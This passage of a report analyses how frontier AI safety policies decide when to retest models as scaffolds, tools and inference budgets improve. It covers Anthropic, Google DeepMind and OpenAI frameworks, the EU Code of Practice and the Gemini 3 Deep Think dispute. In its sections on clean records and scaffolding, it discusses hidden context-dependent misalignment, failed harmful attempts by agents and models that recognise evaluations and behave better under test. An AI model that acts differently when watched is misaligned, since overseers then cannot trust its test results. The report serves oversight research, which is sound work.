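The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not specifically designed its evaluations to establish such a buffer, and it concluded that nobody could yet confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be.

The May 2025 version states the rule almost exactly as in the argument above. If a new or existing model has neither four times the effective compute nor six months of accumulated improvements since the last full assessment, "no further testing is necessary", although the official responsible for the policy may still order it. A footnote lists agent scaffolding among the improvements the six-month condition is meant to cover. The policy counts calendar time because Anthropic did not yet have a more precise metric for the effect of these improvements.

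Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force from July, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model the company offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
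- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic has to use its judgement where the older versions had a factor of 4.

This arrangement is better suited to gains that come after training in one respect, because the reports still cover older models even when Anthropic has trained nothing new. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun an old model's tests with newer scaffolds. A better scaffold around a model already on sale also doesn't trigger a separate analysis, because the rule for public models applies only at release. The gain may go unexamined until the next Risk Report, or longer if that report relies on the old test results.

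Other companies have had similar triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind at first aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Read literally, the three-month condition covers changes to the weights but not a new scaffold around unchanged weights. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires risk assessments to examine abilities including agency and tool use. Testing tool use makes the recorded score more realistic, but it doesn't determine how long that score remains valid.

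### Counting scaffolds as effective compute

One way to repair the rule is to include the enhancements in the measure. If g is the compute-equivalent gain of everything added since the old assessment, the developer would compare

g × E(w′) / E(w)

with k. In the worked example, this gives 12.6 and correctly triggers a new assessment.

But g depends on the benchmark, as the previous section explained, and is sometimes undefined. Suppose a scaffold adds 4 points and the successor has twice the effective compute. On a benchmark where scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the scaffold is equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase, the combined increase is fivefold, and the developer has to retest. On a benchmark where scores rise by 20 points, the scaffold is equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase, the combined increase is 3.2-fold, and the developer doesn't have to retest. A developer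 that wanted to avoid testing could choose a benchmark where scores rise faster with compute.

To measure g, the developer also has to run the model with the new scaffold on relevant tasks. If those are the dangerous tasks that the assessment covers, the developer has to do much of the assessment before it can use the rule to decide whether one is needed. A benchmark that takes less work could serve as a first check, but the result would then depend on how closely that benchmark tracks the dangerous ability. The total also leaves out any enhancements the developer doesn't know about, such as a private scaffold or a secret database.

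A regulator would also have trouble enforcing a cap that included scaffolds or inference compute. Frontier training runs need large data centres, which an authority can find and inspect. Including scaffolds would extend the cap to anyone who can write a short program, and including inference compute would make it depend on how much each customer spends. The combined measure can help a company decide when to test its own models, but it is much less practical as a legal limit.

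### Testing on a schedule

With a calendar trigger, the developer retests after a fixed period, whatever has changed, so the rule needs no common unit and covers new tools, cheaper tokens and scaffolds.

The faster enhancements improve, the more can change between tests. Anthropic's informal estimate of a factor of 3 per year, from the previous section, would mean a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If a model's effective compute had also grown by just under fourfold, the combined increase would be about 5.3-fold under the 2023 rule, which is within the original sixfold buffer, and 6.9-fold under the 2024 rule, which exceeds it. The estimate is too rough to show that six months is too long, but the calculation does show that the interval matters.

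An average rate also hides sudden jumps. If someone releases a scaffold worth 6.3 the day after a test, a developer on a six-month schedule won't examine it for nearly six months. The developer also repeats expensive tests and learns little whenever six months pass without an important change. Testing more often reduces the delay but leaves less time for elicitation, and a hurried test may miss more capability than six months of outside progress would add. Anthropic gave this as its reason for testing less often.

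A retest is useful only if the developer can act on the result. The developer can restrict access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a clean record covers

Effective compute measures what a model can do, but developers also rely on evidence about what it tends to do. The August 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether Anthropic's models could have unnoticed severe misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies the company did not intend. It gives four reasons for its claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, one of which is experience with earlier models. Such experience is reasonable evidence, because a tendency that affects a model's behaviour nearly everywhere should show up in ordinary use.

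The report treats context-dependent misalignment separately, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A model's good record is weaker evidence against these forms, because it covers only situations the model has already been in. Developers gathered that record with particular scaffolds, tools and token budgets, and a new system with the same weights may put the model in situations that the old one never did.

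Let q(x) be the probability that the model does something seriously harmful in situation x, where x includes everything it can read and do, and let d(x) be how often that situation occurs. The overall rate of incidents is

the sum of d(x) × q(x) over all situations.

If the weights stay the same, q(x) stays the same for every situation. But a new scaffold changes d(x), and a record gathered under the old d(x) contains almost no information about situations that never or very rarely appeared in it.

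Suppose a model has completed 10 million sessions without a serious incident. If future sessions are like the past ones, the rate of serious incidents is very probably below 3 in 10 million sessions. But suppose only ten of those sessions gave the model an opportunity for serious harm, such as finding a password to another company's computers. A model that misuses 26% of such opportunities would get through ten of them without an incident about 5% of the time, so ten opportunities are too few to confidently rule out a rate that high.

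Now suppose a new scaffold gives the model wider access, and an opportunity of this kind comes up once in every 100 sessions. The next million sessions would contain 10,000 opportunities and, at a rate of 26%, 2,600 incidents, even though neither the weights nor the model's tendencies had changed. The 26% is the highest rate consistent with the record, not a prediction, and the true rate could well be zero.

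A larger token budget can raise the number of incidents even if the agent encounters no new kind of situation. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 0.1% in an attempt of 100 steps and 9.5% in an attempt of 10,000 steps. A record of short attempts is still informative, but the developer has to compare risk per step rather than per attempt.

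A model can also have a clean record because its harmful attempts failed. An agent that starts to break into a computer but loses track of what it has learned may cause no damage and go unnoticed. With better memory, it might succeed. Developers therefore need to check their logs for harmful attempts as well as actual harm. Otherwise, they could miss the tendency until the agent is capable enough to cause harm.

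The record still has some value despite these problems. Most sessions with a new scaffold will probably resemble earlier ones, and a model that has behaved well in many different situations is more likely to behave well in the next. How far this holds depends partly on whether a new scaffold changes the model's behaviour on the same task.

### Small scaffold effects in safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests this directly. Its main experiment has 60,112 runs of six frontier models in four configurations, including three scaffolds. The four sets of tests measure whether the models show social bias, repeat common falsehoods, refuse harmless requests, or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

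Gringras used blinded scoring, so knowing which configuration had produced an answer could not influence the marks. Gringras also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. These tests provide better evidence of a small effect than failing to find a large one does.

Two of the three scaffolds had little effect on safety when Gringras combined the results for all the models. The third, a map-reduce scaffold, splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and combines the answers. It appeared to make the models less safe, but another possible explanation for the result is that splitting up a multiple-choice question can separate the question from its answer options, so that the model sees an open-ended question instead.

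A further experiment, with 4,400 evaluations of five models, separated the effect of the question format from that of the scaffold. Changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras also built a scaffold that keeps each question whole. On multiple-choice questions, the models passed 772 of 1,100 evaluations both with and without this scaffold. With the scaffold and open-ended questions, they passed 837 of 1,100, about 6 percentage points more.

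The study is good evidence that putting a model inside a scaffold does not generally make it behave worse. It also suggests that some reported scaffold effects are actually caused by question format. It supports treating q(x) as stable when the model receives essentially the same question through a different program.

The combined results are less reassuring about any particular model, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found that the safety of individual models moved in opposite directions, and such changes can cancel out in an average. A developer deciding whether its own model's record still applies needs the result for that model.

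The study provides little evidence about long agentic work. Its benchmarks consist of questions, and its scaffolds change how those questions reach the model. Neither gives the model passwords, lets it work for days or puts it in a position where breaking a rule would help it finish a task. A new scaffold with wider access and a larger budget may introduce these situations, but the study doesn't measure q(x) for them.

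The study is also too small to detect rare behaviour. If Gringras divided the main experiment evenly, each combination of model and configuration had about 2,500 runs. Even zero harmful runs out of 2,500 would not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate would be negligible on a test of common falsehoods but serious for an agent that handles millions of tasks and sometimes has access to sensitive systems.

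Gringras concludes that if even these simple tests are sensitive to format and scaffolding, it is at best an open question whether anyone can reliably evaluate catastrophic risks from models working as agents.

A more informative experiment would run the same weights on long tasks under an old and a new scaffold, plant opportunities for misconduct in both, and count how often the model takes them. The opportunities would have to be convincing, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The August *Risk Report* also lists among its limitations that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

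## How evaluators allow for gains that come later

Evaluators can plan for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer's plan might contain. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's rules, and notes that it doesn't necessarily reflect METR's own ideal. In the November 2025 version, the developer uses state-of-the-art elicitation, leaves a safety margin and decides in advance when it will test again.

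### Stronger elicitation before release

Much of the cost of METR's elicitation procedure, described in the first section, is skilled labour, and the resulting capability gain is hard to predict. Even METR's most elaborate scaffold for GPT-4 produced a gain that could have been due to chance.

Other improvements take little work or money. OpenAI nearly tripled a score by changing two settings, and the AI Security Institute could raise the token budget on its hacking tasks twentyfold for a few thousand dollars. An evaluator with a small staff should probably try better memory settings and a larger token budget before designing an elaborate scaffold.

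It is hard to know when evaluators have done enough to elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: elicitation must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The measures it mentions include fine-tuning and adapting inference compute, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

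Such a standard resembles the one Goemans and colleagues describe. To meet it, an evaluator has to specify the actor and the time available, such as a criminal group with three programmers, $50,000 and six months, and then do at least as well as that actor could in that time.

A test team that might match one such group still can't match all of them combined. Suppose each group has a 1% chance of finding a scaffold that makes the model dangerous. An equally skilled test team would almost certainly miss it, but if 300 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If that group publishes its scaffold, the others can copy it. The evaluator therefore has to estimate what the luckiest of many groups could find, which is much harder than imitating a typical group.

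Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than Google's evaluators do, and concludes that the tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning research, because Google doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google does to speed up that research with AI. Google therefore also uses evidence from its own research to judge how capable its models are. Developers don't have this kind of evidence for criminal misuse, because they don't carry it out themselves.

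### Acting below the dangerous level

A safety margin allows for capabilities that elicitation missed. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn Google that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the margin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

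To see how a developer might choose the size of the margin, suppose a system becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on some test, and the developer tests every six months. The developer thinks that better scaffolds, tools and budgets will most likely add 4 points before the next test (a 70% chance), but might add 10 points (25%) or even 30 (5%). The expected gain is

0.70 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.8 points.

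The obvious choice is a margin of about 7 points, which means adding safeguards once a model scores 53%. The table compares this with two wider margins.

| Margin | Score at which the developer acts | Chance that a model just below that score becomes dangerous before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 53% | 30% |
| 10 points | 50% | 5% |
| 30 points | 30% | 0% |

A margin equal to the expected gain fails nearly a third of the time for a model just below the line, because it doesn't cover the two larger gains. The widest margin never fails in this example, but it would require safeguards for a model that scores 45%, even though that model has a 95% chance of staying below 60%. Customers would lose useful features, or the developer would pay for monitoring that turned out to be unnecessary.

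The choice depends on the small probability of a very large gain, which is also the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a 30-point gain were 15% instead of 5%, the 10-point margin would be too small three times as often.

Nobody has good data for estimating these probabilities. In a forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessment, Eli and Joel extend the 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gain into a trend, but their main conclusion is that the data are insufficient. They call for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for measurements on dangerous tasks instead of an average over ordinary ones. A developer needs both kinds of evidence to choose a margin.

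Goemans and colleagues consider gains from inference compute the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between inference compute and performance. Gains from new scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. Outsiders can't even measure the present gain from restricted assets such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on such forecasts for important safety decisions.

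A margin is also less useful once a model has crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, and was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. The threshold could no longer show how close the new model was to the critical level, so Google ran additional tests and judged that the model was still below that level.

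Google's framework also allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but the size of the margin then depends on the company's judgement. Outsiders may have little to check that judgement against. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the frameworks of leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

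### Testing again after release

A fixed schedule for retesting can leave a sudden improvement unexamined for months. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also watch public leaderboards for AI agents, such as GAIA and SWE-bench, along with GitHub, Reddit and other places where people share new methods. If a new scaffold produced an unusually high score, the developer would rerun its dangerous-capability tests with that scaffold.

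This could shorten the delay from months to days, and the developer wouldn't have to invent the scaffold itself. But leaderboards include only the results people choose to publish, and criminals and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their scaffolds private. Most leaderboards also measure ordinary work, so they might miss a scaffold that helps with hacking. A scaffold tuned to a set of puzzles might also cause a false alarm. Teams usually submit results for the newest models, so an older model can become more capable without reaching the top of a leaderboard.

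Retesting is also harder when a system combines several companies' models, as Land's ARC-AGI-2 solver did with models from three companies. If each company had retested only its own model in a similar scaffold, none would have tested the system that achieved the score. They would have needed access to one another's models, or an outside evaluator with access to all three.

Google's framework has a narrower trigger for retesting. Google checks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run, so a scaffold that outsiders publish for an unchanged model doesn't trigger a check. Google says it uses monitoring after release and external evaluations as evidence, but it doesn't commit to retesting when a particular kind of scaffold appears.

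If a retest goes badly, nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The margin for an open model therefore has to cover every gain people might make for as long as the model remains useful, not just until the next test. If gains added 7 points every six months, a closed model retested that often would need a margin of 7 points, but an open model would need 28 to cover two years. Gains may slow over two years, so 28 could be too many, but the developer can't correct a margin that turns out to be too small. Eli and Joel single out open and stolen models for this reason.

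Open models can also catch up with closed ones by using more inference compute. Goemans and colleagues cite results in which DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Restricting a closed model after a retest finds worrying capabilities may therefore achieve little if an open model can match them with more compute.

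### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, drafted under the leadership of independent experts, sets out one way to fulfil them, but developers may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

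A developer that follows the Code writes a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples cover all the parts of a system that can change while the weights stay fixed:

- The model's capabilities change materially, for instance through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
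- People use the model differently or integrate it into other systems in new ways.
- Other developments show that the old tests are a poor guide to real use, or better test methods become available.

The developer must also run lighter tests at points set in advance, which it may define by time, training compute, inference compute or what the model has access to. The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, safeguard failures and capability improvements after the assessment. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

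The deadline depends on who makes the change. If a developer deliberately changes its own model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. The Code also requires developers to look for such problems. They must monitor their models after release and, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe, give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do.

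These provisions are much better suited to later gains than a trigger based on effective compute, but some gains could still go unexamined. The developer decides whether a change is material. It also has to update its reports every six months, but only for its most capable models, and only if their capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed. An older model can stop getting these updates while people continue to improve its scaffolds. A developer that doesn't search thoroughly for new scaffolds may also honestly believe that nothing has changed.

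Training compute still helps determine which models the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Building a powerful system around a smaller model doesn't push it over that threshold. The experts who led the drafting have urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability, though their main worry was that the current threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

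### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model uses more computation on hard problems. The upgrade started an argument about when a better system needs its own safety tests. 9to5Google (2026) reported on 12 February that the upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google made it available to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies.

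The blogger thezvi collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, asked whether he had missed the document describing the model's safety tests, and thought it would be "nuts" to skip one after such a large jump in capability. He added that companies have a bad incentive if they face scrutiny for disclosing risks but not for publishing nothing. The previous generation had received a separate document of this kind, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

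According to thezvi, Google said that its safety framework didn't require a new assessment for this upgrade, but that it had run additional tests and would publish them soon. Google was correcting an earlier statement.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing a larger problem. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already get capabilities "far beyond" Deep Think from existing models. Most companies had designed their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference made such a difference. He proposed that evaluators measure what a model can do with a very good scaffold and, for example, $1,000 of inference. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think would have changed little, except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

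Thezvi replied that Google needed to run tests either way. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at release, and other companies should do the same. If they couldn't, the upgrade needed its own tests. He also thought Brown underestimated the value of convenience. Working out how to spend $1,000 effectively is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does this for the customer makes dangerous uses easier.

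Land's solver, whose score ARC Prize announced in the same month, supports a weaker version of Brown's claim. It scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which shows that outsiders could get much more from existing models than the developers' own scores suggested. But that was nearly 12 points below Deep Think's score, so it doesn't show that anyone could go far beyond Deep Think.

Both men had assumed that Google had only improved the scaffold. Thezvi later corrected this: the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released shortly afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page also describes the mode as running on top of that model. Scores from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card show how much this matters:

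| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The upgraded Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and 10.9 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think accounts for 46 of those points on the first benchmark and 6.9 on the second. Most of the gain therefore came from new weights, which even a traditional safety framework should examine. Outsiders had argued about scaffolds because they didn't know which model the product used. Developers could prevent this confusion by naming the underlying model whenever they announce an upgrade.

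The model card, published later in February, reports a full assessment focused on Deep Think, which found that the model was below Google's critical levels. In the hacking tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of inference, and it was no more capable even at high levels of inference. The tests were Google's own, but the results suggest that a large gain on puzzles need not carry over to dangerous tasks. Calvin was still right to ask for the results, because nobody outside Google could have known this when the upgrade came out.

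Brown's proposal remains useful, although the case behind it was a poor example. In a later conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he recommends plotting performance against compute when evaluating models and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. Such evaluations are expensive; at $1,000 per attempt, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $500,000.

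An evaluator can also allow for some of the later fall in inference prices by spending more on tests now. If the price of running a model is likely to fall by three quarters, a test that spends $4,000 per attempt today shows roughly what $1,000 will buy after the price falls. The same set of tests would cost $2 million. Evaluators can't do this for scaffolds that haven't been invented yet, so Brown's condition of "a really good scaffold" is the weaker part of his proposal.

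### Governing systems, companies and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing their models but doubt this will be enough. They also propose rules for the other organisations that affect what a model can do.

The paper's first proposal concerns companies that build products on other people's models. Most such products add nothing dangerous, and testing them all would waste effort. But if a coding assistant or general-purpose agent is much more capable than the model inside it, its maker could run safety evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The maker knows its own scaffold and can test changes before customers get them. However, it would be hard to find the few products that need testing among a very large number. Such rules also wouldn't reach people who want to do harm, such as the Chinese state-sponsored group that the paper says built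 a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025.

Rules can also apply to a company as a whole, covering its internal reporting, responsibilities and safety staff. A company might require an extra review whenever it offers a model with extended reasoning. Such a rule would have settled the Deep Think question before release, and it takes few extra resources if the company already has a safety team. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into paperwork, that licences could protect large companies from competitors, and that the approach works badly for open models with no single organisation in charge.

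Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of inference. Goemans and colleagues think these signals would work best together. For example, an automated warning about dangerous content combined with a sudden increase in computation could justify a closer look at a customer's records. However, this raises serious legal and privacy problems. Unusual computation may also be a poor signal, because a hacking attempt at the AI Security Institute's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average, which no provider would notice.

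The paper also discusses rules for agents, such as unique identifiers and limits on what they may access, and tests of how groups of agents behave together. It recommends safeguards that protect society whichever system an attacker uses. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening doesn't depend on measuring the elicitation gap correctly, but each safeguard protects against only one kind of attack.

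Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. One is that it's still best to intervene with developers, because the base model limits what scaffolds and inference can achieve. They reply, as discussed earlier, that dangerous capabilities are coming within reach of more people. This is a good answer for dangers that a widely available model can already produce with the right system, but a weaker one for dangers that only the newest models come close to, where controlling access to those models may prevent most of the harm. Goemans and colleagues don't estimate how many dangers fall into each group, and they call for research to measure how these gains affect models' ability to cross dangerous thresholds.

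The other objection is that the proposals are premature or impractical and would spread limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the obstacles and don't claim that everything could start now, but they argue that waiting to prepare alternatives until model testing has clearly failed would be risky. That justifies research and small trials, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would be worth adopting. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility for safety, although Goemans and colleagues say that model developers should continue to assess their own models.

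The proposals differ a lot in how soon anyone could use them. A developer can watch leaderboards and require extra reviews this year without a new law. Monitoring confidential work in the cloud may first require advances in confidential computing, which protects data during processing.
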